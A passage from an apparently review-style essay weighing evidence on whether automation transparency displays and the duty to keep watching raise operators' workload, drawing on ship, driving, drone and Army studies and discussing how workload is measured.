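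*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of six such experiments, five of which contributed to the workload comparison. On average, participants rated their workload lower with the fuller display, reached correct decisions faster and used the advice more accurately. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment with this kind of task, 131 students each judged 100 missions with each display. They again made faster decisions and perceived a lower workload with the fuller one.

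These results are stronger evidence than a failure to find an increase, because participants reported that the work had become easier. The truck operator would save less work this way, however. Her panel might spare her from comparing two detours, but most of what it shows is about trucks that don't currently need a decision from her.

### Navigators supervising a ship

In a more realistic test with experts, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret the output of a system that steers a ship clear of other vessels and shallow water. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information the job requires, and then developed the display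 in workshops with five.

The experiment used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency. The levels differed in how much of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data the display showed. Greater transparency improved situation awareness without increasing workload. Complex traffic made the task harder at every level, but it did not reduce the navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning when the display was more transparent. This supports the idea that a good display can reduce how much thinking the operator has to do in complicated situations.

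However, the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, and the researchers advised caution in time-critical uses. A truck operator who spends longer reading the panel has less time to watch the map or the video. The study therefore supports the view that showing the reasoning reduces workload, but it does not answer the objection about looking time.

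Transparency does not seem to make up for a lack of time either. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants chose between unmanned vehicles after either 25 or 12 seconds. The shorter limit made them less accurate and increased their workload. More transparency improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from time pressure.

### Combining the results

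A meta-analysis combines the measured sizes of effects from several experiments instead of counting how many were significant. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, summarise one by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, which covered both normal operation and automation failures. It found that transparency had a large effect on the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium effect on their speed. By convention, "large" and "medium" mean differences of about 0.8 and 0.5 standard deviations. People also had better situation awareness and depended more on the automation. Wickens, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, also developed multiple resource theory, which provides one of the main reasons to expect a cost from added visual information.

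For workload, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists the same meta-analysis among reviews indicating that people can use automation more accurately without taking longer to decide or perceiving a higher workload. This finding is weaker than those for accuracy and speed because it reports no increase in workload rather than the size of a reduction.

A second meta-analysis was less favourable. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that the average effect is zero. Both results could be correct if the benefit varies widely between tasks and displays, because an average of ten very different results is uncertain.

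### Whether "no significant difference" means no cost

Most of the evidence that showing a system's reasoning doesn't add work comes from experiments in which researchers looked for a higher workload and did not find one. A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large. Chance produces large differences more often when there are few participants, so a small experiment can miss a real difference.

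The table shows the smallest average effect that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting if each participant tries two displays and the researchers use the usual 5% significance threshold. Effect sizes are in standard deviations of the difference between a person's two ratings.

| Participants | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 34 | 0.5 |
| 73 | 0.33 |
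| 176 | 0.21 |

The first and last rows show the smallest and largest samples in the 2022 review. The second row applies to the navigators if each used all four versions of the display. Their experiment would probably have detected a medium increase in workload, but it could easily have missed a small one.

Experiments that give different displays to different people are less sensitive still. Boyce and colleagues divided 45 students among three displays of the squad member's activity. They predicted that more information would increase workload, but found no significant effect. With 15 students in each group, a comparison between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 1.06 standard deviations. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is a difference of about 16 points. The experiment would have missed an increase of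 six points, which an operator might well notice over a full shift, about four times in five. The prediction may have been wrong, but the experiment is weak evidence against it.

Tatasciore and colleagues planned their sample more carefully. They calculated that 73 participants would give them a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations on how accurately people used the advice. They found no significant effect, although the six experiments together did show one. They thought changes to the task design might explain the null result. So a single null result, even from a well-sized experiment, should not carry much weight.

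Small samples can't explain all of the evidence, though. If transparency usually raised workload by a moderate amount, many small experiments would miss the increase, but nearly all of those that found a significant change would find a rise. In the 2022 review, four papers reported a reduction and two an increase. The combined Australian experiments also found a reduction, which a shortage of participants can't explain. It seems unlikely that well-designed displays add much workload for people who judge proposals, but they could still add a little for people who supervise or monitor.

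Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) cautiously claim in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that the benefits of transparency do not have to come with a higher workload. The experiments support this better than the stronger claim that the truck operator's workload will not rise.

### What the participants had to give up

The other weakness is that many participants had little else to look at, so the extra reading may have taken little attention away from anything else. Participants could spend a whole mission on a single decision, and Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that the task lacks the complexity and multitasking of real work with unmanned vehicles. They also report that in earlier research transparency did not offset the harm that other, non-automated tasks did to people's use of advice. This suggests that transparency saved too little work to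 make up for the demands of a second task, though it doesn't show that transparency made matters worse.

Workload may also be lower because participants understand the advice, or because a detailed display leads them to stop checking it. In one experiment in the 2022 review, airline pilots verified the software's recommended landing sites less when the software was more transparent. Tatasciore and colleagues found that the fuller display made people more inclined to agree with the advice, whether it was right or wrong. *Deciphering automation transparency* criticizes earlier experiments for coupling the extra information with a recommendation, which may have encouraged people to defer to the software.

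The break-even calculation has the same ambiguity. The truck operator saves time if she looks at each feed every 15 seconds instead of every eight, and she will probably find her shift easier. But the result is the same whether she looks less often because the panel shows her what she needs or because it has made her overconfident.

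## The view that the duty to keep watching is the main burden

On the third view, the truck operator already had most of her burden before the manufacturer offered her the panel. For a whole shift, she has to stay ready to notice a mistake that may never happen. If she glances at each of the four feeds every ten seconds, she makes 24 checks a minute, or 1,440 an hour. Each time, she has to decide whether a truck is behaving normally, and it nearly always is. She can't safely skip any check, because she doesn't know which one might reveal a mistake.

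This view would help explain why so many experiments on displays found no change in workload. If watching is most of the work, a display of reasons can raise or lower the total only slightly, and many of those experiments would have missed a change that small.

### How detection declines over a watch

Psychologists call sustained watching for rare events vigilance. Norman Mackworth's studies of radar operators in the Second World War showed that people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. Later researchers found the same decline in many other tasks. Bainbridge's limit of about half an hour is typical, but under some conditions detection declines within five minutes.

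For a long time, researchers usually blamed the decline on boredom. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) explains that they typically regarded vigilance tasks as undemanding and attributed the decline to falling arousal. On this view, a person with almost nothing to do becomes drowsy and misses things. Mackworth's 1950 finding that amphetamine, a stimulant, reduced the decline gave this explanation some support. But common signs of arousal, such as heart rate and skin conductance, do not reliably correlate with how well people detect signals.

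Warm and colleagues argue that watching is hard work and that detection declines because the work uses up mental resources. Part of their evidence comes from transcranial Doppler sonography, which uses ultrasound to measure the speed of blood flow in the brain's arteries. Studies using this method found that blood flow speed changed as detection declined. People also report feeling less engaged and more distressed after vigilance tasks, and both changes are larger when the task is harder. This is hard to explain as simple boredom, since a harder task should keep a bored person more alert.

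The dispute continues. Helton and Russell (2015) describe it as one between under-load and over-load theories, and note that some researchers have sought a compromise. They also explain that, in resource theory, watching depletes the capacity for executive processing, roughly the control of one's own attention and thought, rather than willpower in general. Another possibility is that watchers learn that signals are rare, stop expecting them, and so need stronger evidence before they believe they have seen one.

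Boredom and hard work can also go together. A driver who notices that she is getting drowsy may make an effort to stay alert, which raises her workload even though the road demands little of her. The truck operator could therefore end a quiet shift exhausted on either theory. But if watching uses up her capacity, the panel is one more demand on it, whereas if watching bores her, reading the trucks' reasons might help by giving her something to think about.

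Laboratory vigilance tasks may overstate how hard it is for the truck operator to keep watching. Their signals are often brief or faint, and participants have little else to look at. The operator's video is more varied, and in the earlier example a truck's mistake stayed visible for ten seconds.

### One miss and one false alarm in 40 minutes

Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, tested conditions closer to those of a mature system. They had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors: one miss, when it failed to report a target, and one false alarm, when it reported a target that wasn't there. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm.

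The difference probably arose because a false alarm gives the supervisor something to check. When the software misses a target, the supervisor has to find it without a prompt. The truck operator would face this harder task if a truck drove towards a flooded road that its software had classified as dry. Even with something to check, a third of the participants did not catch the false alarm.

Participants who detected the failures had looked at the centre feed for longer and moved their eyes to it more often. Those who caught the false alarm also had a more complex pattern of eye movements in the two minutes centred on it. More thorough scanning may have helped them catch it, but the two minutes included time after the failure began, so noticing something odd may have made them look around more.

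Changes in trust could make the problem worse. Trust fell among participants who detected the failures and rose among those who did not, presumably because those who missed them thought the system had worked perfectly. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust*, a simulator study of 34 people in a self-driving car, those with more trust looked longer and more often at the displays inside the car. If the truck operator reacted in the same way, missing a mistake would lead her to look more at the panel and perhaps less at the video.

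These results are good evidence that people watch near-perfect systems badly, but weaker evidence that the watching is a burden. Someone who tries hard for 40 minutes may miss an error, and so may someone who stopped trying after ten. To tell effort from neglect, researchers need to measure workload as well as detection, and compare watching with another task. Driving allows both, because the same person can drive a car by hand and then supervise it.

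### Supervising a car in real traffic

If watching is the main burden, a driver should save little effort by letting the car steer and control its speed. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee tested this in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load* (2019), with 16 drivers in a Tesla Model S on Dutch motorways. Half owned a Tesla and were used to its automation, and the other half had never used driving automation. Each drove on a busy section of the Amsterdam ring road and on a quiet, straight motorway, both by hand and with the automation on. They had instructions to stay attentive throughout, and a safety instructor sat beside them.

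The researchers measured workload in two ways. After each drive, participants filled in a version of the NASA-TLX. During part of each drive, they heard a tone every three to five seconds and pressed a button strapped to one finger. The more capacity a driver needs for the road, the longer she takes to press the button. Because the signal is a sound, the task does not compete for her visual attention.

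The two measures gave opposite results for the Tesla owners. They rated their workload about 23 points lower on a 100-point scale with the automation on, while drivers new to automation gave nearly the same ratings either way. Yet across both groups, responses to the tone were on average 38 milliseconds slower when the car was driving itself. The delay was 64 milliseconds on the busy road and 13 on the quiet one, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

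A delay of 38 milliseconds is small: the busy road added 99 milliseconds compared with the quiet one, and drivers were about 240 milliseconds slower while talking. The result is striking mainly because the delay did not go down. According to the international standard for this kind of test, driving by hand typically adds about 52 milliseconds compared with not driving at all. Most of those 52 milliseconds should have disappeared if supervising were much easier than driving.

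Slow responses can also come from boredom, but Stapel and colleagues give reasons to doubt that explanation here. Drivers did not report being sleepier with the automation on, their responses did not slow over time, and the delay was larger in busy traffic, where boredom is less likely. The researchers think the Tesla owners underestimated how much work they were doing. They also consider that owners who liked their cars may have expressed that satisfaction in their workload ratings.

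The experiment supports the view that attentive watching takes about as much attention as driving. It does not show whether attention declines over a long watch, because each drive with the automation lasted only about ten minutes. The instructions and the company in the car probably made participants watch more carefully than on an ordinary commute. Only 14 participants provided usable response times.

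### The same car with and without the duty to watch

A driver who switches from manual to automated driving stops steering and starts supervising at the same time, so comparing the two kinds of driving doesn't isolate the duty to watch. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) came closer in *From Driver to Supervisor*. On a test track in Germany, 30 people with no experience of automated vehicles made three drives of about 17 minutes in the same Volkswagen Golf. They drove manually once, and the car drove itself on the other two drives, following the same route at the same speed both times. On one automated drive they had to supervise the car constantly. On the other they could relax, because the car would alert them to take over if it reached its limits.

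Participants rated the supervised drive about as demanding as driving by hand, and the relaxed drive as easier than either. Average mental demand was 7.4 when they supervised, 6.8 when they drove and 3.8 when they could relax. Effort ratings followed the same pattern. Participants were also more frustrated when supervising than when relaxing.

This is some of the best evidence for the view, because the duty to watch roughly doubled mental demand while the car drove in the same way. But the supervised drive differed from the other automated drive in one more way. About seven minutes in, the safety driver made the car drift slowly to the right, and participants had to notice and correct it. Six of the 30 failed to do so. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the drive, so some of the extra demand and frustration may have come from the drift rather than the watching. The novelty of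 the car may also have mattered, since experienced Tesla owners rated supervising as much easier than driving.

Figalová and colleagues also recorded electrical activity in participants' brains with an EEG. Participants heard beeps through headphones, mixed with unexpected sounds such as laughter or a helicopter, which they could ignore. About a third of a second after an unexpected sound, the brain produces a wave called the P3a. Researchers often treat a smaller wave as a sign that the main task has left less capacity for processing the sound.

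The wave was largest in manual driving, at 1.44 microvolts, compared with 1.05 in the supervised drive and 0.92 in the relaxed one. The researchers warn against reading a smaller wave simply as a sign of higher workload, because the wave was smallest in the drive that participants found easiest. They suggest that drivers may pay more attention to surrounding sounds because the sounds could matter to the task. The EEG data fit the idea that supervisors process less of their surroundings than drivers do, but they don't support the claim that the duty to watch is what uses up capacity.

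### Where supervising drivers look

A driver who supervises an automated car may still have to look at the road as much as when driving manually. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026), 34 people drove in a simulator that switched several times between manual and automated driving. They had no other task. A tablet beside them served as a simple transparency display, showing the speed limit, upcoming events such as roadworks, and whether the car's perception of its surroundings was excellent, medium or poor.

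The share of looking time participants spent on the view through the windscreen did not differ significantly between manual and automated driving. When the car drove itself, they looked at the speedometer about a third as much and at the tablet about 1.6 times as much. The automation had relieved them of steering and checking their speed, but they still watched the road.

People who do not feel obliged to watch the road look at it less. Cai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers spent about 75% of their gaze on the road when driving by hand and 41% when the car drove itself. They group it with studies whose participants also had activities unrelated to driving. In their own simulator, drivers seem to have looked at the road because they had to supervise and had nothing else to do. Cai and colleagues measured gaze and trust but not workload, so the comparison shows how much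 looking supervision required but not how tiring the looking was.

### Where automation lowered workload

Many experiments have found that supervising is easier than driving. Stapel and colleagues summarise an earlier review of 32 studies, mostly in simulators, in which drivers rated their workload 21% lower on average with automation than without it. In the six conditions where they had to supervise the automation, the reduction was only 13.5%. One would expect a smaller reduction if the duty to watch cancels part of the benefit, but the conditions came from different studies and may have differed in other ways.

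Studies on real roads have given mixed results. In one test, professional drivers in a Tesla followed another car along a motorway. They rated their workload at only 19 out of 100, and the rating fell further during the trip. In *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving*, eight people drove three different cars on motorways and in towns and found supervising the automation more demanding than driving manually. Figalová and colleagues point out that all eight were members of the project team, so this result deserves little weight on its own.

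Stapel and colleagues suspect that simulators make supervision seem easier because participants know they can't get hurt. The truck operator is also safe, because she watches from a control room, but a truck's mistake still puts other people at risk. She may therefore find an hour of watching less stressful than a driver would, even though she has four vehicles to watch and a map to search.

It is also hard to measure how demanding supervision is because people do not always keep watching. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload*, found no significant difference in workload between manual and partly automated driving, but drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the automation was on. Supervising may have been easier than driving, which left them spare capacity for other things. Or proper supervision may have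 been harder, and they kept their workload the same by doing less of it. The view that watching is the main burden concerns people who actually watch, so a low workload rating from someone who has stopped watching is not evidence against it.

### Supervising several systems at once

Each extra truck gives the operator more to watch. If she looks at each feed for one second in every ten, a fifth truck takes another tenth of her looking time. The larger fleet will make more mistakes in total, so her shift will be slightly more eventful. But her chance of catching a mistake in any single glance stays the same, because each truck makes mistakes as rarely as before.

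In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured how supervising two systems at once affects mental workload. One system recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. The other kept a ship on its path, and the participant judged from four readings whether to leave it alone, monitor it more closely or take over. In the first experiment, 12 students worked with either one system at a time or two at once, and completed the same number of tasks in both conditions.

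Participants' average workload on the NASA-TLX was 39.8 when they supervised one system at a time and 48.3 when they supervised two, while their self-rated situation awareness fell from 25.0 to 16.6. Since the amount of work was the same, the increase in workload must have come from dividing it between two systems at once. Workload was also about three points higher when participants worked with one system of each kind than with two of the same kind, and they rated their situation awareness lowest when supervising two different systems at once. The truck operator avoids this added difficulty because all four trucks work in the same way.

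The second experiment, with 22 students, tested transparency. The simpler version of the vehicle system gave only its recommendation, while the fuller version also showed the calculation behind it. For the ship, the simpler version pointed out abnormal readings, and the fuller version also analysed them to help with diagnosis. With the fuller displays, average workload fell from about 42 to 36 and accuracy rose from about 75% to 82%.

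This is evidence against the strongest version of the view, that workload comes from watching, regardless of what the display shows. Nuclear operators and supervisors of unmanned aircraft also reported less work with more transparent displays. In Xu's experiments, transparency reduced workload by about six points, and a second simultaneous system increased it by between eight and nine. That suggests the number of systems matters more than the display, but the two figures come from different groups of students. Xu and colleagues did not vary transparency and the number of systems together, so they could not test whether a more transparent display reduces the work added by each additional system.

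Participants in these experiments also had to respond to every task. The experiments therefore represent divided attention well but waiting for a rare event poorly, and an operator supervising four reliable trucks has to do both.

### Whether a prompt to look would relieve the burden

If watching is the burden, the manufacturer might do better to replace the panel with a display that alerts the operator when she needs to look. She could search the map uninterrupted until a truck needed her attention. Figalová's relaxed drive resembles this arrangement, since participants did not have to watch the road unless the car alerted them. They found it much easier than supervising. No alert came during the drive, so the experiment did not test how well they would have responded to one.

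In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) had 34 people with engineering qualifications help simulated driverless vehicles that had stopped and asked for assistance. In one scenario, a vehicle had stopped for a puddle because its software could not determine, given the reflections of nearby buildings, whether it could go on. In some trials, participants also did a memory task to represent other work, such as helping a second vehicle. Even with this added load, they understood the situations well enough and resolved them quickly.

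The study is encouraging, but Schrank and colleagues did not compare these operators with others who had to watch continuously, so it doesn't show how much work the requests saved. It also followed German law, which requires that the vehicle be able to bring itself to a safe state and never need the operator's help urgently. Under those rules, a vehicle in difficulty can wait, so nobody needs to keep watching.

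When one of the operator's trucks stops for a tarpaulin, it can prompt her to check whether the object is a person and wait for her answer. If the software mistakes a flooded road for a dry one, nothing triggers a stop or a prompt. Prompts can relieve her of watching for problems that the software recognises, but she would still have to find the others herself, as participants had to with the miss in the near-perfect automation study.

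Suppose each of the four trucks makes one mistake every 100 hours, so the fleet makes one every 25 hours, and the software prompts her for 95% of them. One mistake every 500 hours then comes without a prompt. If she still has to catch it, she has to watch the feeds as often as before. That takes 40% of her looking time, or 200 hours for each unprompted mistake. The prompts would help her respond to the other 19 mistakes but would hardly reduce the watching.

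Prompts can also take the operator's eyes off the scene at a bad moment. In Cai's simulator, participants looked at the tablet about five times as much when control was passing between them and the car as during automated driving, and they looked through the windscreen a fifth to a third less. If a truck alerted the operator as it approached deep water, she might spend the first seconds reading the message instead of looking at the road.

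The burden of watching would lift only if the manufacturer made the remaining mistakes harmless, for example by having the trucks stop before any standing water, or if the operator's employer accepted that nobody will catch some of them. Otherwise, the operator will still be responsible for mistakes that come without a prompt, and she will have even less practice at spotting them.

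## Whether the measures of workload agree

Researchers can't observe mental workload directly, so they record something it affects, such as a rating, pupil size or response speed. Other things affect these measures too. This is why the Tesla owners could report that supervising was much easier than driving even though their responses to the tone had slowed. It also helps explain why the drivers with the heartbeat display reported more effort but not more mental demand. Whether the truck operator's looks at her panel count as a burden depends partly on which measure the researchers choose.

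### Ratings during and after the task

Besides mental demand and effort, the NASA-TLX covers physical demand, time pressure, performance and frustration. Researchers often average the six ratings into a single score out of 100, which can hide changes that cancel out. If the panel raised the truck operator's effort rating by 12 points but lowered her frustration rating by 12, her average would stay the same. A 12-point rise in effort alone would raise the average by only two points.

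The questionnaire takes too long to fill in during a task, so people answer it from memory afterwards. An operator who had two frantic minutes in a quiet hour has to decide how much those minutes should count. Some researchers therefore also ask for a single rating about every 30 seconds. These ratings can show when workload rises, but each request interrupts the task and adds a little work. An operator who is too busy to answer also leaves a gap in the data when her rating would have been highest.

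A higher workload score doesn't necessarily mean harder thinking. In an experiment published in 2020, Guznov, Lyons and colleagues had people supervise a ground robot that sent them text messages, and made the robot more transparent by putting more information in the messages. Workload rose mainly on the physical demand scale, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. If they were right, the score rose because participants' eyes had more to do. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the fuller messages changed neither situation awareness nor performance.

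Chance could also have contributed. If researchers test six unrelated scales at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will show a significant difference by luck. The actual probability is lower because the NASA-TLX scales tend to rise and fall together, but a result that depends mainly on an unexpected difference on one scale needs repeating.

Giving people more to read does not always raise their workload score. Van de Merwe and colleagues also describe an experiment in which participants evaluated an automated agent's plans for several unmanned vehicles. The fuller displays used text boxes, bullet points, colours, a sprocket-shaped graphic and icons of varying opacity. Neither the NASA-TLX nor a range of eye-tracking measures differed between the levels of transparency. The graphics may have spared participants some reading, or the need to choose a plan may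 have made them study even the simplest display closely. The agreement between two very different measures makes a large increase in workload less likely than either result alone would, though both could have missed a small one.

In other experiments the measures conflict. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (2016) describes a convoy simulation of the RoboLeader kind, in which each group of participants received a different amount of the agent's reasoning. Overall NASA-TLX scores fell slightly as participants received more reasoning, which taken alone would suggest that the fullest display was the easiest to use, but the physiological measures of workload did not follow the same pattern. The separate NASA-TLX scales also differed from the total. Participants were most satisfied with their performance at the middle level of reasoning, and the ambiguous information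 added at the highest level increased their effort.

### Pupils and brain activity

Physiological measures don't depend on a person's memory or opinion of the system. For example, pupils widen during mental effort, and an eye tracker can record this without interrupting the person.

However, pupils also narrow in bright light. If the truck operator's panel has a white background, it may narrow her pupils enough to hide an increase in effort. If it has a black background and replaces a brighter part of the screen, her pupils may widen although she is working no harder. Even with the same screens, her pupils will change when she looks from a sunlit map to video of a dark road. Researchers therefore need to keep brightness constant or correct for it. Van de Merwe and colleagues mention an earlier review that suggested transparency might increase workload, based on pupil size in one study. This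 is weak evidence because the display itself can change pupil size.

Brain activity is even harder to interpret. Devlin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scan-based eye tracking measures are predictive of workload transition performance*, cite EEG studies in which electrical activity in areas associated with thinking increased with workload, but warn that interpretations of such measures can be inconsistent when workload is changing. There was a similar problem in the test-track experiment with the Volkswagen Golf, where the brain's response to unexpected sounds was smallest in the drive that participants found easiest. A driver may process a sound less because she has no capacity left for it, or because she is relaxing and it doesn't matter to her.

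### Three reasons for a longer look

Dwell time is the total time a person spends looking at something, so it doesn't show how long each fixation lasted. The truck operator could spend 2.5 seconds on her panel in ten fixations of 250 milliseconds or in five of 500 milliseconds. Her dwell time is the same in both cases, but the longer fixations suggest that she was taking in more from each spot or struggling with it.

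Suppose she used to read the panel for two seconds at a time and now reads it for four. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Load: the message is hard to understand, or she is too tired to take it in at once.
- Interest: the trucks are driving well, the map is dull, and she wants to know how the software chooses a route.
- Distrust: the panel shows a person in the road, and she looks for a sign that the software has made a mistake.

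Only the first is clearly a burden. Devlin and colleagues interpret longer fixations as a sign that a person is extracting more information, which designers want from an explanatory display such as the squad member's.

Researchers also use looking time to measure trust. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) assumed that pilots who spent more time looking at an automated task trusted the automation less, because they felt a need to check it. They also assumed that pilots who looked back more often at two fast-changing tasks had better situation awareness. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they mean that a pilot who keeps looking at her fuel gauges may count as more aware or as less trusting, depending on whether the automation is managing the fuel.

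The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) helps explain the difficulty by separating trust, an attitude researchers have to infer, from the behaviour it influences. Behaviour also depends on perceived risk. The truck operator may watch a truck more closely outside a school than on an empty road, even if she trusts it equally in both places. What she looks at matters too. In the simulator study of driver attention and trust, people with more trust looked longer at the displays inside the car. A long look at the panel might therefore be a sign of trust, while a long look at the video might be a sign of distrust.

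### How random the gaze is

Two people can spend the same time on each part of a screen but move between the parts in very different ways. To capture this, researchers use entropy, a measure of unpredictability from information theory. Stationary gaze entropy measures how evenly a person spreads her looks over the areas in view:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the proportion of her looks that go to area i. The result is zero if she only ever looks at one area, and highest if she looks at all of them equally often. Gaze transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict where she will look next from where she is looking now:

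Hₜ = −Σ pᵢ Σ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that a look at area i leads to a look at area j. An operator who always checks truck 1, then truck 2, then truck 3, then truck 4 spreads her looks evenly but has a transition entropy of zero.

A new display can raise entropy simply because it gives a person another place to look. Suppose the truck operator gives 60% of her looks to the map and 10% to each of the four feeds. Her stationary entropy is 1.77 bits. If 10% of her looks then go to a new panel instead of the map, it rises to 2.16 bits. Researchers often divide entropy by its highest possible value for the number of areas, which makes the rise smaller, but the result still goes from 0.76 to 0.84. The rise would be the same whether the panel helped her, confused her or only drew her eye with its colours.

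Higher workload doesn't always change entropy in the same direction either. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, reanalysed an experiment in which students kept a moving target inside a square, watched gauges with the help of an imperfect warning system, and retuned a radio when they heard a message. When the target was harder to follow, students concentrated their gaze more, and their stationary entropy fell from 0.72 to 0.58. But stationary entropy was higher among students who received 16 radio messages in 20 minutes (0.72) than among those who received four (0.58). Transition entropy showed the same pattern.

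Both changes gave the students more to do. Cui and colleagues suggest that entropy moved in opposite directions because following the target required continuous attention, while the messages made students switch between tasks. If a panel raised the truck operator's entropy, she would probably be switching more, but the increase wouldn't show how much capacity she had left.

Entropy can still help predict performance. Devlin and colleagues recruited 60 naval flight students to search the video feeds of up to 16 unmanned aircraft while the number of active feeds rose slowly, at a medium pace or suddenly. Stationary entropy helped predict performance in all three cases. Devlin and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which lower entropy was associated with better multitasking, perhaps because participants were concentrating on the areas that mattered.

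### What a second task measures

A person with spare capacity while supervising should be able to use it for something else, so researchers can give her a second task and infer her workload from how well she does it. Her performance shows more directly than a rating whether the display leaves room for other work, which is what a designer wants to know.

As multiple resource theory implies, the result depends on which pools of capacity the second task uses. Performance on a visual search on a tablet, like the one in the heartbeat experiment, drops whenever participants look away, even at something that requires little thought. Pressing a button after a tone is better for detecting a shortage of general mental capacity, but may not detect competing visual demands at all.

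If the truck operator finds fewer damaged bridges with the panel on but responds to tones as quickly as before, the panel is probably taking up time she would otherwise spend looking at bridges, without overloading her. If she also responds more slowly to the tones, the panel may be taking up mental capacity too.

People can also choose which task to neglect. An operator who is determined to find every damaged bridge may keep up her map search by looking less at the trucks, and a researcher who measures only the search will conclude that the panel takes no attention. Poor performance is ambiguous too, since someone bored with a second task may do it badly with plenty of capacity to spare. Researchers have to measure performance on both tasks and tell participants which to prioritize.

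### An Army study whose conclusion does not match its numbers

Vogl and colleagues used nearly all of these measures at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Their 24 participants were qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. On a desktop simulator, they did four tasks at once: switching off warning lights, retuning a radio in response to spoken instructions, keeping a moving circle on a target, and managing the fuel in two tanks. Automation could take over any of the tasks, but it was only about as good as a beginner or slightly better.

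The software estimated the participants' workload from a model of the tasks in progress, not from their pupils or heartbeats. When the estimate went above an upper limit, it was time to automate a task, and when it fell below a lower limit, it was time to give one back. Each participant completed four ten-minute blocks, which combined two differences in design:

- Panel or no panel. In two blocks, an extra panel displayed the estimated workload and the limits, and gave participants some control over how the automation made its decisions. In the other two, they saw only the automation's switches.
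- Voluntary or forced handoff. In two blocks, a switch changed colour to suggest handing over a task or taking it back, and the participant decided. In the other two, the software made the change itself.

Vogl and colleagues expected the panel to reduce workload and improve situation awareness. They concluded that it increased workload (p = .002) and reduced situation awareness (p = .005), and recommended that Army aircraft normally operate without such displays. Because the participants were experienced aviators with several tasks that required visual attention, this would be some of the best evidence that having more to look at increases workload.

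However, the p value of .002 comes from a test that combined ten measures, including ratings, pupil size, heart-rate variability and task scores. It is good evidence that the blocks with and without the panel differed in some way, but not that workload was higher with the panel. Only the separate measures can show the direction of the difference. The table gives the averages for the most important ones, with the p value for the panel's effect, corrected for testing many measures.

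| Measure | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | .765 |
| Rating during the task (1–10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 | .563 |
| Increase in pupil size | 10.0% | 8.5% | 5.4% | 5.9% | .455 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 | <.001 |
| System monitoring score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 | .001 |
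| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 | .006 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 | <.001 |

Participants did not report a reliably higher workload with the panel, during the task or afterwards. Their average NASA-TLX score was about 61 with or without it. Their pupils widened less with the panel. If that difference is meaningful, it suggests less effort or a brighter screen. The researchers tried to account for brightness by showing each version of the display for half of a five-minute rest period before the experiment.

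Only two of the ten workload measures showed a reliable effect of the panel. Multitasking efficiency, which measures how well participants handled the tasks together, and the score for switching off the warning lights were both better with the panel.

The mistake may come from how the researchers prepared the data. They wanted a higher number to mean a higher workload on every measure, so they put a minus sign in front of scores where a higher number meant better performance. Their table gives multitasking efficiency as −0.62 and −0.64 without the panel and −0.76 and −0.83 with it. Efficiency was therefore better with the panel, but it looks worse to anyone who forgets that the scores are reversed. Vogl and colleagues describe it as worse with the panel, both in their discussion and when they interpret a statistical function that separates the two kinds of block.

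The combined test may have added to the confusion. Before running it, the researchers used principal components analysis to reduce the ten measures to seven new scores. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more workload, even if it does on every original measure.

These explanations are guesses. The error could instead be in the printed table, in which case the conclusion might still be right. The report does not resolve the contradiction.

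The conclusion about situation awareness has a similar problem. Some SAGAT questions tested comprehension (for example, which tasks had been automated in the previous round), and others tested projection (for example, how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating). Participants did worse on comprehension with the panel, mainly when the software forced the handoffs. But their average projection score was higher with the panel, at 0.63 compared with about 0.29 without it. In the report's summary, the researchers state that participants were better at both without the panel, but at one point in the conclusion they credit transparency with supporting projection.

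The printed means do not support the claim that the panel raised workload, and they support only half of the claim about awareness. Unless Vogl and colleagues correct the table or the conclusion, their study can't count as evidence that transparency increases workload.

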